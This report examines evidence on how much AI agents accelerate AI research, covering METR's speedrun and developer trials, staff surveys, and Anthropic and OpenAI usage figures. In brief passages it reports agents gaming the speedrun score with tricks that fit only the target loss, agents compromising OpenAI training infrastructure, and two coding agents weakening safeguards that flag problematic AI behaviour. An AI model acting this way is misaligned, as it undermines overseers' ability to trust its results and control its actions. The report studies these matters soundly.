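Agents do less well when they have to decide what to try next without a target to measure against. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone off course, and asked Claude models for a better next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice,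 it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Unlike Anthropic's tests, the NanoGPT speedrun has a long public record of human work on the same problem. It is a contest to train a small language model to a set level of loss as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model starts from the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. In a study from April 2026, METR counted 77 records by 36 contributors since May 2024. Together, these records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

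Much of this progress came from applying what was already known. METR attributes a 6.7-fold speed-up to techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries, 3-fold to adaptations of existing work and 1.6-fold to new inventions, which multiply to roughly the total. In a later study, METR estimated that a 1% speed-up took about two hours of work with a borrowed technique and about eight times as long with an invented one.

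This helps to explain how Claude could reach a 52-fold speedup in Anthropic's test, where it started with unoptimised code and could apply one known improvement after another. Improving on the latest speedrun record requires finding something that dozens of contributors have missed.

The official history credits AI agents with four of the 77 records, each shared with a person. The first was record 32, so agents contributed to about 9% of the records from then on. Four different teams built the agents specifically for research and optimisation. METR rated all four contributions shallow or moderate, on a scale that goes up to deep ideas and breakthroughs. One agent, Station, also found a bug that people had missed, in which compiled code had silently ignored a setting for months.

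METR does not conclude that agents have shallower ideas than people, because four records are too few to tell and recent human records look similar. But people have produced at least one breakthrough in the speedrun. The third record introduced Muon, a new rule for updating a network's weights, which developers later used to train the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. So a discovery at this scale can matter at the frontier, although many others may not.

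### What a 1% improvement costs

A list of successes cannot show how much agents speed up research, because it leaves out failures and costs. Suppose a company announces that its agent has made the speedrun 1% faster, but doesn't say how many runs this took. METR estimates that people need about $2,500 of labour for the same gain. If the agent succeeded in a single $500 run, the gain came at a fifth of the cost of human labour. If the company ran the agent 100 times at $500 each and only one run worked, the gain cost $50,000, or 20 times as much as human labour.

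The speedrun's history leaves out failed attempts by both agents and people. METR does not know how many failures came before the agents' four records, how much compute the agents used or how closely people directed them. Two leading human contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that did not work.

In July 2026 METR proposed the "expenditure horizon", a measure that counts these costs. It is the budget at which an agent working alone achieves the same improvement as people given the same amount of money. The agent achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The measure relies on the assumption that an agent finds the easy improvements cheaply and then runs out of ideas sooner than people do. If agents stopped falling behind at larger budgets, they would no longer have an expenditure horizon.

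To estimate the cost of human labor, METR asked the two contributors about six of their records, which had taken about 142 hours in total and improved the training time by 9.8%. METR combined their answers with a language model's estimates for the other records and arrived at about 16 hours of work per 1% improvement. At $150 an hour, this comes to $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

METR then had six models try to improve on record 78, with up to $10,000 for each run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains were random variation in training time and disappeared when METR retested the final code. The other four models had expenditure horizons of between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a final improvement of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 managed about 1% with a horizon of $2,300. At METR's estimated rate, $10,000 of human labour would have produced an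 improvement of about 4%.

The speedrun's maintainer judged that about 70% of the ideas from the two best models were good enough to accept, but called them "mostly fiddling with knobs". The rejected changes included tricks that worked only for the exact target loss, such as freezing part of the network when the loss was almost low enough. With automatic scores in general, an agent can raise the score without achieving what it is meant to measure.

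The horizon is rough because it depends heavily on the estimate of human costs. Claude Opus 4.8 has a horizon of $3,300, but it would be $14,400 if people needed $10,000 for a 1% gain, and $120 if they needed only $1,000. METR thinks its estimate of human effort is probably too low, partly because it leaves out the research behind borrowed ideas, so the true horizons may be higher. The test covers only agents that work alone, whereas most researchers use agents as assistants. Developers have also released stronger models since the test.

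### Looking for an acceleration in public records

In August 2026 METR examined seven public optimisation records and found no clear acceleration in any of them. If AI were making optimisation much faster everywhere, such records should eventually improve faster too. Two of the records are for training contests, the NanoGPT speedrun and a similar one for image recognition on CIFAR-10. Two are for mixed-integer programming, which covers planning problems with whole-number choices. The others are for text compression, the chess engine Stockfish and the theoretical limit on the speed of matrix multiplication. By contrast, discovery of software vulnerabilities accelerated sharply. Disclosures for the encryption library OpenSSL rose from 6 in all of 2025 to 39 in 2026 by early August.

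Some of the seven records could hardly have shown an effect from AI. The speed figures for Gurobi, a commercial program for mixed-integer problems, stop in 2025. The compression record has not changed since October 2023. The limit for matrix multiplication falls only when somebody proves a new theorem, so there is no program for an agent to run and time. The chess engine Stockfish is more informative, because a third party tests every version on the same hardware. It has gained about 50 rating points a year with no sign of acceleration, and its developers have credited a language model in only one small change.

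The training contests give less clear evidence of AI's effect. An AI system from the company Hiverge cut the CIFAR-10 training record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, but some earlier records brought similar gains. By August the NanoGPT speedrun had five contributions credited to AI. Progress on the speedrun was slow from January to August 2025 and has been regular since September. METR says undisclosed AI use could be part of the reason.

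METR calls the lack of acceleration "somewhat of a puzzle", since Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported in January 2026 that a simple model made progress on all five optimisation problems they tried, at little cost. One possible explanation is that people have spent far more on using AI to find vulnerabilities than on the speedrun. Anthropic alone has pledged up to $100 million in model credits for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, while the two speedrun contributors METR interviewed had each spent about $3,000 to $4,000 on computing. But METR's own runs suggest that money was not the main obstacle in the speedrun, at least for mid-2026 models, because the agents found little even with $10,000 each.

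A difference in difficulty fits those runs better. A large program can contain many separate flaws, so finding one leaves plenty of others. The speedrun's code is short, and its contributors have already removed most of the obvious waste. METR also considers poor data as an explanation. It used agents to collect the data and warns that mistakes probably remain. Errors could hide an acceleration in some of the records, but this is less likely for Stockfish because its tests are standardised.

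Secrecy could also hide an acceleration, because AI companies have good reason to keep efficiency gains to themselves, though they do announce some. OpenAI, for example, said that work by its GPT-5.6 Sol model had made text generation more than 15% more efficient. Anthropic has also limited how much the public version of Claude Fable 5 will help develop frontier models, so outsiders may have weaker tools for this work than the company's own staff. Secrecy could plausibly keep faster progress in training methods out of the NanoGPT record, but it probably isn't hiding faster progress on Stockfish, since AI companies gain little by concealing improvements to a chess engine. The public records are therefore evidence against a broad acceleration of optimisation up to August 2026, but they cannot rule out one in the companies' own training code.

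## Time saved on single tasks

METR's speedrun tests covered agents working alone. For AI used as an assistant, the simplest measure is the task speed-up. If a job takes four hours without AI and two hours with it, the speed-up is 2. This doesn't mean the person is twice as productive, because people use AI mainly where they expect it to help most, and they spend some of the saved time on work they would otherwise have skipped.

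### Ten times faster, 45% more valuable

Suppose an engineer spends 8 hours of a 40-hour week on small coding jobs. If an agent makes these jobs ten times faster and the engineer still spends 8 hours a week on them, those 8 hours produce what used to take 80. Together with the other 32 hours, that makes 112 hours' worth of work by the old standard, or 2.8 times as much as before.

But the engineer used to do only 8 hours' worth of these jobs. The other 72 hours' worth are extras, such as a nicer dashboard for looking at data. If the extras are worth a quarter as much per hour as the old work, the week is worth 32 + 8 + 18 = 58 ordinary hours, so the tenfold speed-up has made the engineer's work 45% more valuable.

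In METR's terms, the factor of 2.8 is the uplift on new tasks, because it is based on the engineer's present mix of work. Uplift on old tasks, based on the mix before AI, is only about 1.2 (40 hours of that work would take 32.8 with AI). As in METR's example of documents and code changes, the gain in value lies between the two uplifts. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) proves that this is always true for people who divide their time as well as possible, provided that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much.

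The differences between these measures grow as AI gets faster, even if nobody does frivolous tasks. In a more extreme version of METR's example, AI cuts the time for a code change from five hours to one. The uplift is then 1.67 on old tasks and 3 on new ones. The uplift in value is 2.24 if the two kinds of work complement each other as METR assumes.

When someone uses AI for work they never did before, the time saved can overstate the benefit by any amount. *Formal Uplift* gives the example of one of its two authors, who began building personal apps when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one at the first attempt. Each app took minutes instead of months, but he had built almost none before, which suggests that they weren't worth much to him.

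To divide their time well, people also need to know how much AI speeds them up. METR's first randomised trial gave good reason to doubt that they know this.

### The 2025 trial

Field experiments found that AI increased output by 14% to 51% on measures such as lines of code, which can rise without more useful work being done. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) later dealt with this problem in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* by having developers list their tasks before they knew whether they could use AI.

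The 16 developers worked on large open-source projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They submitted 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each task, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers could use any tool or none, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour. The recorded time included making any changes that other developers requested in review.

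Tasks took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Among outside experts, economists predicted a cut of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%. The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take long (the correlation between forecast and actual times was about 0.6), but they misjudged the effect of AI.

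Screen recordings help to explain the slowdown. Developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they did accept. The slowdown was worse on tasks they knew well. They also wrote 47% more lines of code, relative to the forecast size of the task, when AI was allowed. Measuring output in lines of code would therefore have shown a gain even though the work took longer, which is one reason to be careful with figures like Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code.

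The 19% figure is now out of date. It describes tools from the first half of 2025, used by people who knew their projects unusually well, and Becker and colleagues warned at the time that it might not apply to other settings or later models. By May 2026, METR described agents that could complete some software projects of several days or weeks on their own. The gap of about 40 percentage points between what developers believed and what happened is still relevant because most later evidence is people's own estimates. As far as METR knows, no other study has compared a survey with an experiment on the same people using the same measure.

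### Developers who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, and METR (2026) reports results for 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, a speed-up of about 1.2. The 47 new developers took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second.

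METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because the trial missed some of the people and tasks that benefit most from AI. More developers than before refused to take part, since they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand. Another didn't complete any of the tasks in which AI was forbidden.

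Withholding even a few tasks from a trial can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks that AI doesn't speed up and one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a 1.9-fold speed-up. If the developer withholds the long task, the trial shows no speed-up.

However, we can't infer the size of the missing gain from the refusals. In the first trial, some developers said that work took less effort with AI, and many kept using Cursor even though it had slowed them down on average. People may refuse to give up AI because it makes work more pleasant. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept a day without AI.

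A reanalysis of the data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and only 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The highest of the 57 developers' estimated speed-ups was 25%, which is probably partly due to luck. However, the analysis can't account for tasks that developers never submitted.

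Agents have also made it harder to measure how long a task takes. A developer who works on something else while an agent runs may finish both tasks sooner, but timing either task alone won't show the saving. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the trial method unreliable for these reasons, but still concludes that recent models speed developers up. METR has considered running shorter trials, paying participants more, and giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to work either with or without AI on every task, which would stop developers from holding back particular tasks but would probably make even more of them refuse to take part.

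### Estimates from coding-agent transcripts

Researchers can estimate time saved from records of ordinary work, so nobody has to give up AI for the study. In February 2026 METR analysed 5,305 transcripts of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from seven of its own technical staff. It used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts of the work without AI. METR then divided that figure by the time the employee actually spent, which it estimated by counting ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message.

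The resulting speed-ups ranged from about 1.5x to 13x across the seven people. The person with the largest speed-up ran an average of 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. Each ten-minute window counts only once no matter how many agents are working in it, so running several at once raises the measured speed-up. The increase may be a real gain, but the extra tasks may also be less valuable.

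METR regards these numbers as a soft upper limit on how much more productive its staff became. The judge's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of the 34 human estimates METR compared them with, and most were too high. Staff also estimated their own speed-up as lower than the judge did. Time spent reading an agent's work without typing might not be counted, which would inflate the ratio further.

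The transcripts also contain a lot of optional work. METR looked at eight code changes by one employee and found that about half would never have happened without AI. Those changes accounted for 47% of the time all eight would have taken by hand.

Transcripts also cover only the part of the day in which people use the agent. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with a speed-up of 4 and four hours in meetings. Without AI, that day's work would have taken 20 hours, so the overall speed-up is 2.5. But this is the speed-up on the mix of tasks the researcher does now that AI is available. If the researcher had also divided the day equally before AI, the old day's work would now take five hours instead of eight, a speed-up of only 1.6.

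### Asking about value

If extra tasks distort measures of speed, researchers can instead ask people how much more valuable their work has become. In its survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR asked about value in three ways: how many months last month's work would have taken without AI, how many copies of the respondent without AI the team would need to hire, and what fraction of the value the respondent would have produced without it. The medians were between 1.4x and 2x, compared with 3x for the question about speed.

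METR intended the first and third questions to give roughly the same result, but they didn't. Many people evidently have no settled number in mind, and the wording influences their answer.

The median answer to one of the questions was 1.3 for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and, as a forecast, 2.5 for March 2027. The first trial was under way in March 2025, and its participants believed that AI had made them about 1.25 times as fast when it had slowed them down. The survey covered many other kinds of work, so 1.3 may still be right for its respondents, but we would also expect a figure like that if they were making the same mistake.

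Seven people gave at least two value estimates of 10 or more. METR was able to examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group in the survey. METR leans towards thinking that they knew about the earlier trial and corrected for it, though they may have overcorrected.

The median respondent would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, which suggests that their reports of the benefits are sincere. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because it had to estimate the salaries with a language model and partly because most of the value goes to employers. The sample is also not representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply.

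### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

Figures from people who build frontier models are more relevant to AI research, and most published ones come from Anthropic. In August 2025, Anthropic staff reported using Claude in 60% of their work and being 50% more productive as a result. Later surveys appear in the company's system cards, which describe each new model's abilities and risks.

In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that 16 technical staff estimated their own productivity gains at between 30% and 700%. The mean was 152% and the median was 100%, or a doubling of productivity. If only one person answered 700%, the mean without that answer would be about 115%. Anthropic deliberately included people in infrastructure and maintenance roles. An earlier survey of power users, which wunan quoted on the forum LessWrong, also had a median of twofold, but its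 mean was over threefold.

The Opus 4.6 survey was mainly meant to find out whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Five of the 16 respondents first answered that it already could, or that it probably could within three months if given better tools. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had either misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It then relied on the survey in a report on the risks of automated research.

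METR criticised this survey in May 2026 in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. It noted that 16 people is a small sample and that the most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as anything below a 50% chance. The introduction told staff that the survey would help rule a higher risk level in or out, which METR thinks may have influenced their answers, and one table asked about capabilities that "we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied high capability, which could have put pressure on them, although METR saw no sign that it had. One of the five never directly answered the original question. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

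These flaws bias the results in different directions. Leading questions and selective follow-ups would make the model look less capable of replacing a researcher. METR also doubts that people can judge AI's effect on their work. If Anthropic's staff make the same mistake as the developers in the 2025 trial, they overestimate their own productivity.

For the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, the median estimate in Anthropic's March 2026 poll of 130 staff was a fourfold gain over working without AI. The model's card, published in April, gives a geometric mean of about the same size. (A geometric mean multiplies the answers instead of adding them, so a few huge ones distort it less.) It's unclear how much of the rise from twofold to fourfold is due to the model, since the two surveys covered different people.

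The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic thinks the true gain is somewhat below fourfold and cites METR's findings on overestimation. Developers in the 2025 trial believed they were about 1.5 times as fast as they really were. Dividing 4 by 1.5 would give 2.7, but the tools and the work have changed a lot since then, and nobody knows whether the error is still the same size.

Anthropic also notes that such gains don't speed up research by the same factor, because research also needs compute. It followed up several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Each contribution was real, but smaller than it had first seemed or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. In a separate survey of 18 staff, only one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher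 or engineer.

By November 2026 the figure had risen again. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) mentions informal reports from Anthropic staff of a roughly 12-fold uplift from the company's internal models. She doesn't say how many people this is based on or what they were asked. Cotra, who works at METR, uses "uplift" to mean researcher uplift, which is equivalent to people working faster at everything, including thinking and talking to colleagues. If the staff meant only that their current coding tasks would take 12 times as long by hand, the claim is much less surprising, because one METR employee had already reached about 13 by that measure in January. Cotra takes the reports seriously partly because they are close to her own estimate of about tenfold, based on the pace of Anthropic's progress.

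## AI use and code output inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Staff surveys depend on people's guesses about how they would have worked without AI. Anthropic and OpenAI also publish counts of what their staff and agents do, taken from work records. Overconfidence can't distort these counts, but they measure activity, which can rise a lot without any more research getting done.

### What the counts measure

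Two of the four common measures of AI use and code output are code merged and agent running time. Code merged is the number of lines that engineers add to the company's shared codebase. It rises if an agent writes 300 lines for a job that a person would have done in 100, or if engineers accept code for tools that nobody ends up using. Agent running time is the total hours that all agents spend working. If ten agents work on the same bug for an hour and an engineer keeps one of the fixes, the total is ten hours. Agents that are slow or stuck also raise it.

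Token use is the amount of text that models process. Companies often convert it to dollars at API prices, the rates outside developers pay to use the models. If staff switch to a model that costs twice as much per token, the dollar figure doubles even if the tasks stay the same. The figure also rises if the model reasons at greater length before answering.

Of the four measures, the number of experiments is the closest to research, because researchers find out which ideas work by testing them. But a researcher can raise the count by splitting one experiment into ten small ones, or by repeating it to reduce noise. When an agent can set up a test in minutes, people may also run tests that were not worth the trouble before.

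Better research can lower these counts. When an agent finds a bug before a training run, researchers run one fewer experiment, and engineers often improve a program by deleting code.

### Anthropic's merged code

Anthropic can attribute more than 80% of the lines merged into its production code to Claude. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but they include scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the lower figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's code and the lines not attributed to Claude include automatically generated files.

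The timing suggests that Claude caused most of the eightfold rise in code per engineer. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models began working alone for longer. Anthropic says it doesn't reward staff for lines of code, so engineers had no obvious reason to pad their output.

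The two figures together also suggest that most of Claude's code adds to what engineers used to write rather than replacing it. If an engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 80% of it, Claude's share is 6.4 times the engineer's entire 2024 output. At most, an amount equal to that 2024 output can have replaced code that people used to write. The rest is either new work or more code for the same work.

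Some of the new work is clearly useful. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, so nobody would have done this work without AI. The fixes made the service more reliable, but they did not speed up AI research by four years.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a statement by Alphabet, Google's parent company, that AI generates 50% of new code at Google. The figure covers the whole company, so the share at Google DeepMind could be quite different. It also isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 80%, because companies can count AI-written code in different ways.

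### Whether Claude's work succeeds

A success rate is harder to inflate than a line count. Anthropic has Claude read the records of coding sessions and judge whether the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier.

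One such session began after a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally have taken two to three days.

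The rate still depends on the judge and on the users. If both the researcher and the judge miss a mistake, the session counts as a success. Researchers may also have learned which problems to give to Claude. Anthropic warns that changes in workload can cause short-term fluctuations, though these alone probably don't explain a rise of 50 points.

Code that works today can still cause problems later. Many of Anthropic's staff thought that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not all agreed. Claude now reviews every proposed code change at the company. In a retrospective test, this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website.

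### Better than a bad decision

In Anthropic's test of research judgement, Mythos Preview's next step beat the researcher's 64% of the time. The test used 129 moments from sessions between January and March 2026, and Anthropic picked each one because the researcher had gone astray there. The result therefore doesn't show how often the model would beat researchers on typical research decisions.

Anthropic states this limitation itself. It ran the second test, on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, to check the judge for bias, and the models won only about 20% of those. Combining the two results gives an idea of how Claude might do on ordinary decisions. If d is the share of a researcher's decisions that are detours, and all the others are strong choices, Claude's suggestion would be better in this share of cases:

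0.64 × d + 0.20 × (1 − d)

If one in ten of the researcher's decisions is a detour, Claude would beat the researcher about 24% of the time. It would do so more than half the time only if over two thirds of the decisions were detours. The calculation is rough because many real decisions are neither clearly good nor clearly bad, and because the 20% is for the models in general, not Mythos Preview alone.

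The judge also had information about how each session turned out, including that the researcher's detour had failed. Nobody had tried Claude's suggestion, which might have failed too. The rise from 51% to 64% between models is more reliable evidence, because all the models were tested on the same moments. An agent with these scores could give useful second opinions when a researcher is stuck, even if it isn't ready to lead the investigation.

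### OpenAI's agent hours and spending

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that as of mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents ran for less total time than people worked. OpenAI counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the figure into 24.8 hours of agent time per eight-hour human day, and warns that it doesn't establish a 3.1-fold productivity gain. Three agents that run throughout the working day would produce nearly the same number. So would a single agent that runs day and night, even if it spent most of the night on a mistake.

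Spending rose even faster. According to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, OpenAI's chart shows the median researcher's daily use of agents, at API prices, near zero in February and about $150 by June. By mid-August the median was more than $600, and the top tenth used more than $7,000 each. By October the median had reached $2,400 and the threshold for the top tenth $23,000, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), which covers a second OpenAI report, from November. These figures fit Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

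At METR's rate of $150 an hour, $2,400 would pay for two eight-hour days of human work. But the $2,400 is a list price, and running the agents presumably costs OpenAI less. OpenAI also says the increase can reflect more expensive models and changes in how the models and the software around them behave, as well as more activity.

*The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. The increase for employees in legal roles was 13-fold. Token use grew partly because OpenAI's staff have largely moved from ChatGPT to Codex, the company's coding agent, which works through many steps instead of just answering a question. These increases don't imply that researchers or lawyers became more productive by the same factor.

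### Tasks that agents finish without help

OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that does clearly specified research work while people direct it. Some of these tasks would keep a skilled researcher busy for a few days.

| Estimated human time for the task | Finished without human help, March 2026 | October 2026 |
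|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. But OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, which could affect the comparison because success rates vary widely by kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, compared with 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve trained models.

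If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work, and monitoring grew from a fifth of the tasks to half, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 52% with no improvement in the agents. OpenAI's September report listed monitoring among the uses that had grown notably since January. Researchers may also hand over harder tasks as they come to trust the agents, which would make the agents' improvement look smaller than it is. The published figures do not separate these effects.

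Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the 25% as agents failing 75% of complex inference coding tasks. This overstates the failure rate, because the 75% also includes tasks that an agent completed after a person stepped in. OpenAI's September data suggest that such cases are common. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention, so counting tasks completed with help more than doubles the success rate.

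That earlier analysis also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Research often has uncertain outcomes, so the agents' record on tasks with a clear result may overstate how well they do research. A wrong answer to a research question can be harder to spot than a crashed program because it can look much like a right one.

### Experiments have grown more slowly than agent use

OpenAI set its record for experiments per active experimenter in August 2026, while its supply of compute was growing. The timing was odd because on 20 July OpenAI had shut down part of its training infrastructure after finding that agents had compromised it, and it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. On 7 August it also put stricter security rules on its new Astra model because of early evidence of dangerous hacking ability.

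In the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. Researchers found other uses for the chips, and the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. Counting experiments gives the substitute experiments the same weight as the work they replaced, so the count can reach a record high in a month when researchers could not freely run the experiments they most wanted.

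The number of experiments seems to have nearly levelled out after August. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, compares the charts in OpenAI's November report. It reports that since July, agent use had risen about tenfold and code per contributor had grown to roughly eight times its earlier level, while experiments per researcher had barely increased by comparison. This is one reader's interpretation of a chart, and experiments may still have been growing slowly, but the gap between the trends is too large to be explained by misreading the chart by a few per cent.

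The simplest explanation is a shortage of compute. Agents can write the code for a hundred experiments, but the experiments still need chips, and the agents use chips that could run experiments. If compute is the limit, more agent use could still help researchers choose and design experiments, but it would not let them run many more.

A survey in the November report gives this explanation some support. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep their coding agents, but only 30% of its compute. If the headcount figure is the break-even point, six people with agents are worth about as much as ten without. Agents would then make each person about 1.7 times as valuable, far less than the eightfold rise in code. But the question was hypothetical, and probably few respondents had thought carefully about losing 40% of their colleagues.

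The average experiment may also have become larger or better designed, in which case a flat count would hide real progress. Or the average number per person could stay flat because more people run experiments. If 100 researchers run 10 experiments each and agents then help 50 colleagues run 4 each, the total rises from 1,000 to 1,200 while the average falls from 10 to 8.

Agents may also be helping with work that never appears as an experiment. In OpenAI's September data, technical help was one of the fastest-growing uses, and posts to one of the main internal support channels had declined. Several teams that held office hours for researchers had seen attendance fall, and one had stopped holding them. These declines are better evidence of a benefit than token use, because researchers needed less help from colleagues. High-level planning remained a minimal share of the agents' output, although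 a good plan can be short.

### Proposed indicators of automation

Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without knowing how much compute the average experiment uses and how much the agents use. Compute use is one of 14 indicators that Chan and colleagues proposed in March 2026 for tracking the automation of AI research. The indicators cover how much of the work AI does, how fast AI progresses, and whether human oversight keeps up.

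| Indicator | What it records |
|---|---|
| Research tests | How well AI does tasks such as replicating papers and choosing ideas to test. |
| Comparative trials | How people, AI systems and mixed teams perform on the same research tasks. |
| Tests of oversight | How often a company's safeguards catch an AI system that has instructions to sabotage research. |
| Misalignment tests | Whether AI systems tend towards behaviour such as sabotage, flattery or gaming their scores. |
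| Compute efficiency | How much less compute it takes each year to reach a given level of performance. |
| Staff surveys | How researchers use AI and how much they think it helps with each kind of task. |
| High-stakes decisions | How far AI is involved in decisions about research priorities, training runs and releases. |
| Researchers' time | How people divide their hours between activities, according to tracking software. |
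| Defects | The share of AI-produced code and analysis that has defects, at each level of human checking. |
| Subversion incidents | How often, and how seriously, AI systems try to undermine real research work. |
| Headcount | The number and seniority of researchers, and how widely their performance varies. |
| Use of compute | How a company divides its compute between research activities. |
| Capital share | Spending on compute as a percentage of all spending on AI research and development. |
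| Permissions | Which actions AI systems may take with human approval and which without it. |

Several of Chan and colleagues' indicators would show how people's work changes as agent use grows. If researchers spend less time writing code and more time checking it, for instance, a record of their hours would show that checking had become the bottleneck. A count of merged lines would not show this, and Chan and colleagues do not include lines of code, agent running time or tokens as indicators in their own right.

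These indicators can mislead too. A rising capital share could mean that agents are replacing researchers, or only that the company is buying more compute. If a company spends $4 billion a year on compute and $1 billion on everything else, its capital share is 80%. Doubling its compute spending for a larger training run would raise the share to 89% with no automation. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the indicators together. In their example, there would be reason for serious concern if a company used AI in more high-stakes decisions while defects in AI-produced work became more common.

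OpenAI's November report covers topics including agent use relative to labour costs and where researchers direct their effort. OpenAI estimated that its researchers' work on safety and alignment grew by 77% from January to September, the largest absolute increase of any research area it tracked. It attributes the growth to new hires, transfers and the aftermath of a July incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. The estimate is a proxy based on categorised contributions, not a full record of working time. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI also disclosed a subversion incident in October, in which two internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

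Companies still choose what to publish. Chan and colleagues expect companies with strong test results to share them for marketing and recruiting, while weak results may go unreported. For commercially sensitive indicators, such as compute use and the capital share, they suggest governments set up confidential reporting and possibly publish only industry totals.

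## From more code to more research: estimating researcher uplift

Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code, but that doesn't mean they did eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Kwa argued in July 2026 that the increase in code can still help narrow down how much more research they did. He estimates that coding agents alone probably gave Anthropic a researcher uplift of more than 2, with a central estimate of about 2.5, which is equivalent to every researcher working 2.5 times as fast at everything. This is Kwa's own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.

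### The simple case

The simplest version divides research into coding and everything else, and combines them with the Cobb-Douglas function that economists use for capital and labour:

Y = c^β · n^(1−β)

Y is research output, c is the amount of code and n is the amount of other work, such as reading, planning and discussing results. Each is a multiple of its level before AI, so all three start at 1. The exponent β is the share of working time researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at 0.5, roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable.

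With this function, people who divide their time well keep spending the same share of it on each activity, however fast one of them becomes. If AI gives no help outside coding, n therefore stays at 1, and eight times as much code gives

Y = 8^0.5 · 1^0.5 = √8 ≈ 2.83

The result depends heavily on β. The uplift is 3.5 if coding took up 60% of the job before AI, 2.3 if it took up 40%, exactly 2 if it took up a third, and 1.7 if it took up a quarter. Kwa says he is quite uncertain about β and that a more thorough analysis should vary it.

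### Allowing for bottlenecks

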